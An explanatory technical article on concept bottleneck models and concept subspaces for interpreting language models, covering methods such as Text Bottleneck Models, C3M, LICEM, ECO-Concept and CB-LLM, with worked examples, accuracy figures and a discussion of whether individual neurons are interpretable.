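# Concept bottlenecks and concept subspaces for explaining language models

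## Concepts, hidden states and bottlenecks

Concept bottlenecks and concept subspaces are two ways of tying a language model's output to concepts, which are properties of text that a person can name, such as "overpriced" for a restaurant review or "sports news" for a newspaper article. A concept bottleneck is a layer whose units each stand for one concept and through which the prediction must pass. A concept subspace is a part of the model's internal space that represents a concept or a group of them. Both come from research that tries to make the explanation part of the computation. The more common practice is to train a model first and study it afterwards.

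Researchers built concept-based systems for recognising faces and animals around 2009, but neural networks that went straight from pixels to answer soon overtook them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the design for deep networks, again with images. Text classifiers with concept bottlenecks followed from 2023. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a language model that Guide Labs pretrained with about eight billion parameters and a concept layer in front of its output.

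### From text to logits

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector for each one. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer first lets every position draw information from other positions. It then passes each vector through a small network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), whose inner units are called "neurons" in interpretability research. The vector at one position after one layer is a hidden state, written h. It typically has hundreds or thousands of unlabeled entries.

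To predict a token, the model compares the final hidden state with a learned vector W_y for each token y in its vocabulary:

ℓ_y = h · W_y

The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The sum ℓ_y is a logit, a score that can be any real number. The softmax function turns all the logits together into probabilities. A classifier does the same with one weight vector per class instead of one per token. For a yes-or-no label, a single logit is enough. The logistic function σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)) converts it to a probability, so a logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5.

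A logit is a sum of terms, one for each entry of the hidden state, and anyone with access to the model can list them. But the list doesn't explain the logit, because the individual entries have no agreed meaning. Concept methods try to replace these terms with ones that correspond to named concepts.

### Explanations after training and explanations in the computation

Most interpretability tools analyze a model that has already been trained. Feature attribution estimates how much each part of the input affected the output, often by altering the input and observing how the output changes. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a concept in the model's hidden states. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. People or other models then name the features.

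Each tool's explanation differs from what the model computed. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) call this difference the fidelity gap in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. Many attribution methods rely on a simplified local approximation of the model. A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains the information, but the model may not use it. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the hidden state with some error. Researchers can narrow the gap by changing an internal component and measuring the effect, but Gao and colleagues note that such experiments yield many small local findings that are hard to combine into an account of the model's behaviour.

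Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what the model actually used, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a reader. If a review classifier has learned to count exclamation marks, "Positive, because the diner praises the food" is a plausible but unfaithful explanation. Madsen and colleagues argue that chain-of-thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, can likewise sound right without any connection to the computation that produced the answer. Because an explanation can have one property without the other, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a survey by Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), treats evaluating them as separate problems.

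Gao and colleagues propose a structural test for built-in interpretability. The interpretable parts must lie on the critical path of the computation, so that modifying them directly alters the output. A model that predicts concepts and the label in parallel from the same hidden state fails this test. Koh and colleagues point out that overwriting every concept value in such a model leaves the label unchanged. Passing the test shows that the model uses a unit, but not whether the unit represents the concept it is named after.

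### The original concept bottleneck model

Koh and colleagues start from training examples that each contain an input x, a list c of k concept values that annotators supplied, and a target y. A function g predicts the k concept values from the input, and a second function f predicts the target from those k predicted values alone. The whole model is f(g(x)), usually drawn as x → c → y. To convert an ordinary neural network, they resize one of its layers to k units and add a loss that trains each unit to predict its concept.

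Training therefore involves two losses. The concept loss measures how far the predicted concepts are from the annotated ones, and the prediction loss measures how far the final output is from the target. In independent training, f learns from the true concept values and g learns separately, so f first meets predicted values at test time. Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to whatever g produces. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

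prediction loss + λ × concept loss

where λ sets how much the concepts count. As λ approaches zero the result is a black-box model, the same network without any concept supervision. A very large λ gives something close to sequential training.

They tested this on 36,369 knee x-ray data points, with ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour. On the x-rays, the joint bottleneck predicted arthritis severity slightly better than the black-box model, with a root mean square error of 0.418 against 0.441. On the birds, it did somewhat worse, with a species error rate of 19.9% against 17.5%, and the other two training schemes had error rates of about 24%. The bottleneck models predicted the bird attributes much more accurately, with error rates of 3.1% to 3.4%, against 9.3% for linear probes on the black-box model.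 This is fair evidence that a network's representations will not necessarily be organised around human concepts unless it is trained that way.

The bird figures need some care because a model can score well on the attribute labels by recognising the species. The original annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote per species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled as having black wings, even in photographs where the wing is out of sight.

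Besides providing a readable middle layer, the design allows intervention, in which someone changes a concept score by hand while the model runs. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can set that score to zero and get a new prediction. When Koh and colleagues simulated an expert who corrected some of the model's concept mistakes, accuracy rose well beyond that of the black-box model. They caution that an intervention changes a number inside the model, not the patient's knee. Correcting the model's swelling score could make the predicted grade more accurate even though swelling might accompany arthritis without causing it.

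### A worked example

A classifier might use three concepts to decide whether a restaurant review is positive. Its last step, f, is linear. It multiplies each concept score by a fixed weight, then sums the products and a constant called the bias, which is 0.2 in this example.

| Concept | Score | Weight for "positive" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| tasty food | 0.9 | 2.0 | +1.80 |
| overpriced | 0.7 | −2.5 | −1.75 |
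| slow service | 0.1 | −1.5 | −0.15 |

The contributions and the bias add up to a logit of 0.10, which is a probability of 0.525. The classifier is close to undecided because the negative contribution from the price nearly cancels the positive contribution from the food. Setting "overpriced" to zero raises the logit to 1.85 and the probability to 0.864.

This explanation is easy to read because the last step is linear. Removing "overpriced" raises the logit by exactly the 1.75 listed in the table, whatever the other two scores are, so the explanation also predicts how an intervention will change the logit. The change in probability does depend on the other scores, because the logistic function is curved. If f were a deeper network, the effect of "overpriced" could vary with the quality of the food, and no single column of contributions would describe it. Madsen and colleagues describe the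 original model as linear in its last step, which was true for the bird task. For the x-ray task, Koh and colleagues used a small three-layer network, so it was possible to intervene on the concepts, but they had no fixed weights to read.

The arithmetic is exact, but 0.7 may not measure overpricing. Suppose many diners in the training data loved a restaurant's terrace, and there is no concept for terraces. Joint training can then reduce the prediction loss by raising "tasty food" from 0.90 to 0.97 whenever a review mentions the terrace. Both values still count as "yes, tasty", so a check of concept accuracy would miss the change. This is an example of leakage, where concept scores carry information that helps the prediction but is not part of the concepts' stated meaning. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) attributes the finding to several papers from 2021 onward, and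 researchers have since developed ways to measure leakage. Another response to missing concepts is to add a side channel of unnamed units beside the bottleneck, which can carry information such as the terrace's appeal, but the named concepts then explain only part of the prediction.

### Concept vectors and concept subspaces

A concept can also exist as a direction in hidden-state space. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) gives a toy example with a three-neuron model. A researcher collects the model's activations while it processes text about cats in many contexts, averages them, and gets something like [0.8, 0, 0.35]. The direction from the origin to that point is a concept vector for "cat". The dot product of a new hidden state with this vector gives a concept score. Adding a multiple of the vector to the hidden state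 is an intervention, also called steering in text generation.

The bottleneck and the concept vector are closely related. If the concept layer computes each score as a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, then the weights for "overpriced" form a vector in hidden-state space, and the layer measures the hidden state along k chosen directions, one per concept.

One direction may not be enough to represent a concept with several aspects. In a restaurant review, for example, "price" covers both how much the meal cost and whether the diner thought it worth the money. A concept subspace is a low-dimensional part of hidden-state space, spanned by one or more directions, that represents one or more concepts. If the columns of a matrix V are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the subspace, then VVᵀh is the part of h inside the subspace, and h − VVᵀh is the rest. Gao and colleagues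 cite concept embedding models, which Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2022, as a similar kind of bottleneck. These models represent each concept with a learned vector instead of a single number, which leaves room for nuance. However, a point in a sixteen-dimensional subspace is harder to interpret than a single score such as 0.7 and needs further explanation.

### Are neurons already readable?

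This machinery would be unnecessary if each of the model's neurons stood for one recognisable thing, but for several years most of the field believed that they do not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), an article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. This is called polysemanticity. The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two, explaining that polysemanticity is an observed phenomenon that can arise without superposition.

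*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, argues that the field had misread its evidence. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped to establish the older view. The essay counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata argues that much apparent mixing is the result of a neuron generalising from what it first detected. For example, one neuron began by detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

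The 90% depends on judgement calls that Cammarata sets out openly, including how weak an activation has to be before it is ignored and what counts as one thing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), warns that the figure is not directly comparable with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI could interpret. Results for GPT-2 XL, the model in the 2023 work, allow a closer comparison. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), Cammarata now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in that model have one main meaning. The increase from 1.7% is still very large, though better tools and a different standard both contribute to it.

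Two technical papers followed in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in another Qwen model, and its language-modelling loss rose by only 2.9%. They report that a judge model, given short written descriptions of neurons, could distinguish passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy, but they concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic examined both what activates neurons and what they add to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, but adds "John" to the output in both cases. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two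 unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and does not see it as a major change to the big picture, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). He also doubts that knowing some of what a neuron does can guarantee a complete account, since the same neuron may play another role in combination with others. Another objection is the number of neurons involved. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

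The difficulty of interpreting neurons is therefore a much weaker reason to use concept modules than it was in 2023. Another reason still applies, which is that a doctor or content moderator usually wants to know about a short list of properties chosen in advance, such as the ten in the x-ray bottleneck. Neurons lie on the computation path, and many now seem to have a describable function, but training determines those functions and someone has to find the descriptions afterwards.

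## Text classifiers whose concepts are scored by a language model

A concept bottleneck needs a list of concepts and, for training, a score for every concept on every example. The knee x-rays came with annotations for ten clinical concepts, but few text datasets have anything similar, partly because an annotator may have to read a whole document to judge one concept. In 2023, researchers began using large language models to propose the concepts and score the examples. The resulting classifiers usually end in a short sum that a reader can check, but the numbers in that sum come from another opaque model.

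### Text Bottleneck Models

*Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Text Bottleneck Model (TBM). OpenAI's GPT-4 proposes the concepts and scores them, and only the linear model on top needs training.

Each concept resembles a questionnaire item. It has a name, a description, a question about the text, the allowed answers, a guide to when each answer applies, and a number for each. For the concept "build quality" in product reviews, "positive" counts as +1, "negative" as −1, and "uncertain" and "not applicable" as 0.

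The concept list starts empty and grows over 30 rounds. In each round, the program looks for texts that have similar concept scores but that the current model predicts badly. It gives GPT-4 these texts, a description of the task and the concepts found so far, and GPT-4 proposes a new concept that would tell the texts apart. A further prompt fixes ambiguous questions and formatting errors. The program then retrains the linear model with the new concept and keeps the concept only if predictions on 100 randomly chosen training texts improve by more than a set threshold.

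Suppose the list of concepts so far contains only "atmosphere" and "food quality". One diner likes both but finds the menu limited and gives three stars, while another likes everything and gives five. Both reviews have the scores (+1, +1), so no model that uses only these scores can distinguish them. Adding "menu variety" to the list gives the two reviews different scores.

To score a text, GPT-4 extracts the relevant passages, reasons about them and picks one of the allowed answers. Linear regression (for star ratings) or logistic regression (for classes) then learns a weight for each concept. The weights show which concepts matter across the dataset, and the scores and extracted passages explain an individual prediction.

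Ludan and colleagues tested TBMs on 12 datasets, mostly with 250 training texts and 250 test texts to limit the cost of GPT-4 queries. On three sentiment classification tasks, TBMs averaged 89.6% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on the task and 84.0% for GPT-4 with up to ten examples in its prompt. On six other tasks, including topic classification and fake news detection, TBMs averaged 74.5%, compared with 82.3% for GPT-3.5 and 76.5% for GPT-4. The gap was widest for fake news, at 75.5% against 95.0%. They suggest that sentiment divides naturally into independent parts that can be added up, whereas the truth of a claim may depend on when someone made it.

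Three of the authors also rated the generated concepts on six datasets. Only 1% were irrelevant to the task, but 25% duplicated other concepts and 15% restated the label, such as "overall restaurant quality" for predicting a restaurant's rating. The authors call this leakage too, although here the extra information is visible in the concept's name. Such a concept explains almost nothing, because GPT-4 rates the whole review and the linear model passes the rating on. In five repeated runs on restaurant reviews, the two most accurate models both contained such a concept, so some of their accuracy may come from GPT-4 doing the task directly.

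GPT-4's scores were much more reliable in some domains than in others. Graduate students answered the same concept questions, and for the median concept GPT-4 agreed with them 89% of the time on restaurant reviews but only 55% on fake news. One of the fake news concepts was "fact checking", and GPT-4 responded that it could check texts without any outside source. The linear model shows how much weight such a score received, which helps a person find the problem but doesn't make the score meaningful.

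A reader can therefore see how a TBM turns scores into a prediction, but not how GPT-4 produced the scores. GPT-4's extracted passages and written reasoning help a reader check a score, but, like any chain-of-thought, they may not describe how GPT-4 arrived at it. The design offers some protection against hidden leakage of the kind in the terrace example, because a score usually has only three possible values and GPT-4 is not trained to make the final prediction more accurate. But GPT-4 could still mark the service as "positive" because the review is enthusiastic in general, and the linear model could not detect this.

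Readable concepts can also expose faults in a dataset. On SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the TBM used concepts such as "hypothesis truthfulness" that concern only one of the two sentences. Researchers had already found that models can exploit this bias in the data, and the concept list makes it easy to see.

### C3M and noisy concept labels

*Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) uses ChatGPT to extend a small set of human labels. Its method, C3M, trains an ordinary concept bottleneck, so the finished classifier doesn't call ChatGPT. The backbone is a smaller language model such as BERT or RoBERTa. One added layer turns its hidden state into concept scores, and another turns the scores into a label.

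Tan and colleagues use two datasets. One has 1,755 restaurant reviews for training, with human labels for food, ambiance, service and noise, plus 2,000 reviews without concept labels. The other has only 100 labelled film reviews and 1,000 unlabelled ones. They first ask ChatGPT what matters in judging a film besides acting, storyline, emotional arousal and cinematography, and it suggests concepts such as soundtrack and directing. They then discard concepts that hardly any review mentions, such as a restaurant's Wi-Fi, which leaves ten concepts for restaurants and eight for films. ChatGPT fills in each missing concept label as positive, negative or unknown, with three human-labelled examples in the prompt.

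These labels contain many errors. ChatGPT's labels matched the human labels 69% to 79% of the time on the restaurant concepts and 61% to 73% on the film concepts. Its accuracy for restaurant noise was 77.7%, slightly below the 78.7% it would have reached by always answering "unknown", since most diners don't mention noise.

To limit the damage, C3M blends examples during training, a technique known as MixUp. It pairs each example with a random partner from the combined data and draws a random number λ between 0 and 1. If λ is below one half, the method uses 1 − λ instead, so the original example always makes up at least half of the mixture. The blended hidden state is

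z = λz₁ + (1 − λ)z₂

and the same formula blends the concept labels and the final labels. With λ = 0.8, a review that a person labelled "service: positive" and one that ChatGPT labelled "service: negative" give a training target of 80% positive and 20% negative. If ChatGPT was wrong, the error enters this mixture at a fifth of its strength. In other mixtures the wrong label has the larger share, but the network still has less reason to memorise it.

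On the extended restaurant data, a RoBERTa bottleneck without blending predicted the rating with 69.9% accuracy and the concepts with 91.5%. Blending raised these figures to 72.9% and 96.3%, and the black-box model reached 73.1% on the rating. There is good evidence that the bottleneck lowers task accuracy only slightly. The concept figures are harder to interpret, because the extended test data include reviews that only ChatGPT labelled. For films, the same model reached 96.4% concept accuracy, but ChatGPT's labels matched people's at most 73% of the time, so much of the measured accuracy must be agreement with ChatGPT.

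The last layer of C3M is linear, so its contributions are as easy to read as those in the worked example. A person can also overwrite a concept score with a value typical of "positive" or "negative", and Tan and colleagues found that correcting several concepts substantially improved predictions. The network that produces the scores is still opaque. Unlike GPT-4 in a TBM, it is also vulnerable to leakage, because Tan and colleagues train the concepts and the label jointly. They chose joint training because it worked best, and they attribute the advantage to concept scores that are "better aligned with the task labels", which could also describe leakage.

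### How many queries labelling takes

If a language model judges one concept in one text per query, labelling m texts for n concepts takes m × n queries. A TBM with 250 training texts and 30 concepts needs 7,500. The restaurant data for C3M, with 8,113 reviews and ten concepts, need at most about 81,000. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, work out the figure for DBpedia, a topic classification dataset with 560,000 training texts, for which they had 476 concepts:

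560,000 × 476 = 266,560,000

They also timed the open model Llama3-8B-Instruct, which took 8.75 hours to label 1,000 of these texts. At that rate, the whole training set would take a little over 200 days. More hardware would shorten this, and one prompt can cover several concepts, but the model would still have to make 267 million judgements. Sun and colleagues avoid these queries by comparing sentence embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a text.

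C3M collects its labels once, and its small backbone then scores new texts without further queries, whereas a TBM needs GPT-4 to judge every concept for each new text. With 30 concepts, a platform that checks a million posts a day would need 30 million judgements daily. Ludan and colleagues propose training a smaller model to imitate GPT-4's scores, which would reduce the cost but add another opaque model that makes its own mistakes.

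### LICEM: fixed concepts with changing weights

TBM and C3M give each concept one weight for the entire dataset. This is a problem when a concept's importance depends on context. Side effects usually count against a drug, but a patient may mention them and add that most other medications cause them too. De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Linearly-interpretable concept embedding models for text analysis*, address this with LICEM, which calculates separate weights for each text.

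The open language model Mixtral 8x7B first turns the text into a hidden state. As in concept embedding models, a trained layer then gives each concept its own vector, or embedding, and a small network reads a score ĉ_j from the embedding of concept j. Another network uses the same embedding to calculate a weight ŵ_ij for each class i, and one more calculates a bias b̂_i from all the embeddings. The logit for class i is

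ℓ_i = Σ_j ŵ_ij ĉ_j + b̂_i

A bar chart can display each term, as in an ordinary linear model. For the drug review, the chart would show a high score for "side effects" but a weight close to zero. Training penalises large weights and biases, so that most explanations contain few terms and don't depend too heavily on the bias.

Self-LICEM trains on only the final labels, without concept labels. Mixtral answers a yes-or-no question about each concept, and its answers replace the scores ĉ_j. *Self-supervised Interpretable Concept-based Models for Text Classification* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2024), which presents an earlier version of the method, likens this to having a language model intervene on the concepts every time the classifier runs. Self-LICEM must query a large model for each new text, but a separate network trained to imitate Mixtral's answers did 2% to 7% worse on a measure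 of concept accuracy.

The results look strong until one compares them with those of a plain linear bottleneck that uses the same answers from Mixtral. These are test accuracies from De Santis and colleagues:

| Dataset | Classes | Black-box model on Mixtral's hidden state | Plain linear bottleneck | Self-LICEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB (restaurant reviews) | 3 | 88.8% | 82.7% | 89.6% |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 2 | 86.9% | 85.0% | 88.4% |
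| Banking-77 (customer queries) | 77 | 91.8% | 7.9% | 89.3% |
| CLINC-OOS (user requests) | 151 | 85.1% | 12.4% | 76.9% |

The concept answers alone support fairly accurate predictions on the two review datasets but are almost useless on Banking-77. A decision tree and a small neural network given the same Banking-77 answers reached only 8.3% and 7.7%, so the poor result isn't caused by using a linear model. The answers don't contain enough information to tell 77 kinds of query apart. Self-LICEM's other 81 percentage points have to come from the weights and biases, which networks calculate from embeddings that people can't interpret.

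If Mixtral answers "yes" to a concept, then ĉ_j = 1 and the concept's contribution equals the weight ŵ_ij, which can depend on anything in the embedding. The bar chart accurately shows the final sum, but because the weights aren't fixed, a reader can't predict from the concept answers alone how the model will classify the next text. On tasks with many classes, the weights can carry information that the concepts don't describe, and the chart shows it under the concepts' names.

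De Santis and colleagues argue that LICEM does rely on its concept scores. They measured the causal concept effect, how much the output changes when someone alters a concept, and found large effects for the concepts that should matter most, such as food and service in restaurant reviews. This is good evidence that interventions work, but it doesn't rule out the problem with the weights, because switching a concept off removes the whole product ŵ_ij ĉ_j, including any information the weight carried. They measured this on three datasets with two to four concepts each, but not on the datasets where the plain bottleneck failed.

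The comparison with Mixtral itself is also mixed. When De Santis and colleagues asked Mixtral to classify the film reviews directly, it was right 95.1% of the time, compared with 88.4% for Self-LICEM. On Banking-77, though, Mixtral was right only 78.3% of the time.

### Adjectives as concepts for hate speech

Concept lists are easy to write for restaurants, because diners mostly agree on what matters, but harder to write for hate speech. The lists that language models propose for hate speech tend to mix targets, topics and styles, such as "personal threats" and "irony or sarcasm". Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, use only adjectives as concepts. They collected words that earlier research had used to describe hate speech and counter speech (replies to hate that use facts, warnings or empathy), and social scientists then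 extended and refined the list.

A language model scores how well each adjective fits a post. The scores come from the model's probabilities because its written answers can vary between runs of the same prompt. This way, the same post always gets the same scores. A small classifier then predicts the label from these scores. Its relevance gate learns how much each adjective should count, and its training penalises the use of many adjectives at once, so an explanation consists of a few words like those a moderator might use to describe the post.

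The classifier achieved an average macro-F1 of 0.69 on five datasets from platforms including Twitter, Reddit and YouTube. F1 combines the share of the model's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and macro-F1 averages this over the classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. The classifier beat the most recently published results on four of the datasets. Adding a text embedding alongside the adjectives improved performance by 1.8% on average, so the adjectives miss some useful information that the embedding provides.

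Of the designs that use a language model for scoring, this one gives people the most control over the vocabulary. The scores are also repeatable, which is useful for an audit, but they can be wrong in the same way every time. If the model labels a joke between friends "hostile", the explanation will show that this adjective led to the decision, but not why the model assigned it. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't make the language model itself transparent.

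### Learning concepts without labels

Most concept classifiers for text still depend on an explicit list of concepts, often proposed by a language model, as *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) points out. A classifier can also learn its own concepts during training, but then someone has to work out what they mean. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to make that easier with ECO-Concept, which trains the concepts to be describable.

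ECO-Concept starts with 20 random vectors, which become concepts during training, and a RoBERTa backbone that turns the words of a text into hidden states. The concepts compete for each word through an attention mechanism, so each word is assigned to only a few of them. A concept's score is the total attention it receives across the text, and a linear layer predicts the label from the 20 scores. Besides the prediction loss, training uses one term that encourages each concept to pick out similar content in different texts and another that pushes different concepts apart.

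Once the classifier works, a second stage of training begins:

1. GPT-4o sees ten texts in which a concept is especially active, together with the attention on each word, and writes a summary of what the concept seems to detect.
2. GPT-4o-mini receives the summary and marks the matching words in other texts, without seeing the classifier's attention.
3. Training reduces the squared difference between these marks and the actual attention, with more emphasis on concepts that affect predictions strongly.

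If the summary is good, GPT-4o-mini will mark roughly the words that the concept attends to. A concept that responds to complaints about waiting times would pass this test more easily than one that responds to both waiting times and punctuation. When GPT-4o finds no meaning in a concept, training pushes that concept's activity toward zero. The cycle repeats until the summaries stop changing, which took at most three rounds.

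Sun, Wang and colleagues report that ECO-Concept's accuracy is comparable to or better than black-box BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on seven datasets, and significantly better than earlier methods that discover concepts without labels. They criticise TBMs for relying on an opaque language model to score the concepts in a text. ECO-Concept avoids this when it classifies a new text, since a reader can see which words produced each score and how the linear layer weighted it. But RoBERTa's hidden state for a word also contains information about the surrounding words, so a highlighted "slow" doesn't show everything the concept responded to. The concepts are named from the texts with the highest attention, and a concept may respond to something else when it is only weakly active. The training signal also rewards concepts that GPT-4o can describe, which may not be the ones that help a person.

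Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a small language model to build concept labels without human annotation or queries to a large model. Their method, CT-CBM, adds concepts one at a time, choosing those that are both important for the prediction and identifiable in the text. It aims for a complete set, meaning one that contains the information the classifier needs. They report better completeness and more accurate concept detection than competing methods. A more complete set should also make leakage less likely.

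With only 50 training reviews, TBMs improved until they had about five concepts, then got worse as they began to accept overly specific ones such as "menu misrepresentation". In *Adaptive Concept Discovery for Interpretable Few-Shot Text Classification*, Zheng, Liu and Chen (2026) handle very small datasets by predicting only from the similarity between a text and each concept, so they don't have to train a separate model on a handful of examples.

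Like the TBM, *AnyBottle* (2026) adds concepts by examining the classifier's mistakes, but it takes them from an existing pool, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder, instead of asking a language model to propose them. It leaves the backbone unchanged and uses a black-box classifier built on the same backbone as a teacher. In each round, it adds the concept that best accounts for the bottleneck's errors in cases where the bottleneck and the teacher disagree. It then trains the bottleneck to predict from the first few concepts alone, so easy texts need fewer concepts than difficult ones. On six image datasets and two text datasets, it needed fewer concepts than other annotation-free methods and stayed close to the black-box model's accuracy. A shorter list is easier to inspect, though features from a sparse autoencoder still need names.

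## How CB-LLM turns a pretrained model into a concept-based classifier

Asking a language model about every concept in every text is too slow for large training sets. Sun and colleagues presented the Concept Bottleneck Large Language Model (CB-LLM) at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. It scores concepts by comparing sentence embeddings, which takes much less computation, so it can be trained on all 560,000 texts in DBpedia. Sun and colleagues also built a text generator under the same name, using a different training procedure.

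The classifier uses a pretrained backbone (RoBERTa in most experiments) and ends in a linear layer like the one in the restaurant example. Building it takes five steps. ChatGPT proposes the concepts, an embedding model scores each text on each concept, and a correction step edits the scores using the class labels. The backbone then learns to reproduce the edited scores, and the linear layer learns to predict the class.

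### Generating and scoring the concepts

CB-LLM prompts ChatGPT once per class to generate concepts. The prompt for negative film reviews contains four hand-written examples, such as "lack of emotional impact", and a request for 100 other features that are often present in such reviews. Including the examples, each class has 104 concepts, which makes 208 for SST2, a two-class dataset of sentences from film reviews. Each concept belongs to the class whose prompt produced it, and the correction step depends on this assignment.

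Because the prompts ask about classes, some concepts come close to naming the class. The DBpedia task is to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, and its concepts include "the artist's enduring legacy" for artists and "the genus or family of plant" for plants. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced several of CB-LLM's components for use in image classifiers. Its method deletes any concept whose embedding is too similar to a class name, because a bottleneck containing the answer would defeat the purpose of an explanation. It also removes near-duplicates and concepts that the bottleneck fails to learn. CB-LLM's five steps don't include these filters.

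To score the concepts, an embedding model E turns each text x and each concept name c_j into a vector. The score is the dot product of the two:

S_j(x) = E(c_j) · E(x)

The score is high when the model represents the text and the concept as similar in meaning. Each text and each concept goes through the model only once, so m texts and k concepts take m + k passes. DBpedia takes 560,476 passes, compared with 267 million queries to a language model. The table takes its labelling times from Sun and colleagues and its dataset sizes from an earlier workshop paper on the same classifier, *Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* (Sun, Oikarinen and Weng, 2024).

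| Dataset | Task | Training texts | Concepts | Time to score all texts with embeddings | Time for Llama3 to label 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | film reviews, 2 classes | 6,920 | 208 | 9 seconds | 3.4 hours |
| Yelp | reviews of businesses, 2 classes | 560,000 | 248 | 1.6 hours | 8.1 hours |
| AG News | news articles, 4 classes | 120,000 | 216 | 15 minutes | 4.3 hours |
| DBpedia | encyclopedia entries, 14 classes | 560,000 | 476 | 1.7 hours | 8.8 hours |

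On DBpedia, embeddings are about 3,000 times faster per text. But similarity mostly measures whether two texts are about related things. A review that praises a restaurant's "reasonable prices" is about prices, so it may score fairly high on "overpriced". Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may not match human reasoning, so they introduce the correction step.

### Correcting the scores with the class label

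Automatic concept correction keeps a score only if it is positive and the concept belongs to the text's true class y:

S′_j(x) = S_j(x), if S_j(x) > 0 and concept j belongs to class y
S′_j(x) = 0, otherwise

If the diner who praised the "reasonable prices" left a positive review, the correction sets "overpriced" to zero, along with every other concept from the negative list. The correction needs no further queries and takes almost no time. It applies only to the training texts, so the classifier handles new texts without their labels.

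### Training the bottleneck and the final layer

The backbone turns a text into a hidden state, and the concept layer turns the hidden state into k activations, one per concept. Training adjusts both until the activations resemble the corrected scores. To measure the resemblance, Sun and colleagues use "cosine cubed", a function from Oikarinen and colleagues:

sim(a, s) = (ā³ · s̄³) / (‖ā³‖ ‖s̄³‖)

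Here a stands for the activations and s for the corrected scores. The bar means that each list is shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the cube applies to every entry, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The result lies between −1 and 1. Cubing makes the strongest concepts dominate, because an entry twice as large as another becomes eight times as large.

CB-LLM applies the function to one text at a time, across all concepts, whereas Oikarinen and colleagues apply it to one concept at a time, across all images. CB-LLM's training therefore rewards matching the pattern of concepts within each text, but never directly compares how strongly two restaurant reviews express a concept such as "overpriced".

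Once the bottleneck has learned the scores, a ReLU function sets all negative activations to zero. Sun and colleagues do this because a negative value is ambiguous. For "delicious food" it could mean that the review doesn't mention the food or that the food was bad. The linear layer then computes the class logits from the remaining activations A⁺:

ℓ = W A⁺ + b

It learns the weights W and the biases b by minimising

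prediction loss + λ [α‖W‖₁ + (1 − α) ½‖W‖₂²]

The part in square brackets is an elastic-net penalty. Penalising ‖W‖₁, the sum of the weights' absolute values, drives many weights to exactly zero. Penalising ‖W‖₂², the sum of their squares, discourages very large weights. Sun and colleagues set α to 0.99, so the penalty acts almost entirely on the absolute values and leaves each class with fewer concepts to inspect. The contribution of concept j to class i is W_ij A⁺_j.

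Training CB-LLM takes about as long as ordinary fine-tuning, at 9.18 hours on DBpedia compared with 9.20 hours for the black-box model. But each new task needs a new concept list and another round of training. *Concept Layers* (2025) criticises CB-LLM for being task-specific and for relying on an external language model to generate its concepts.

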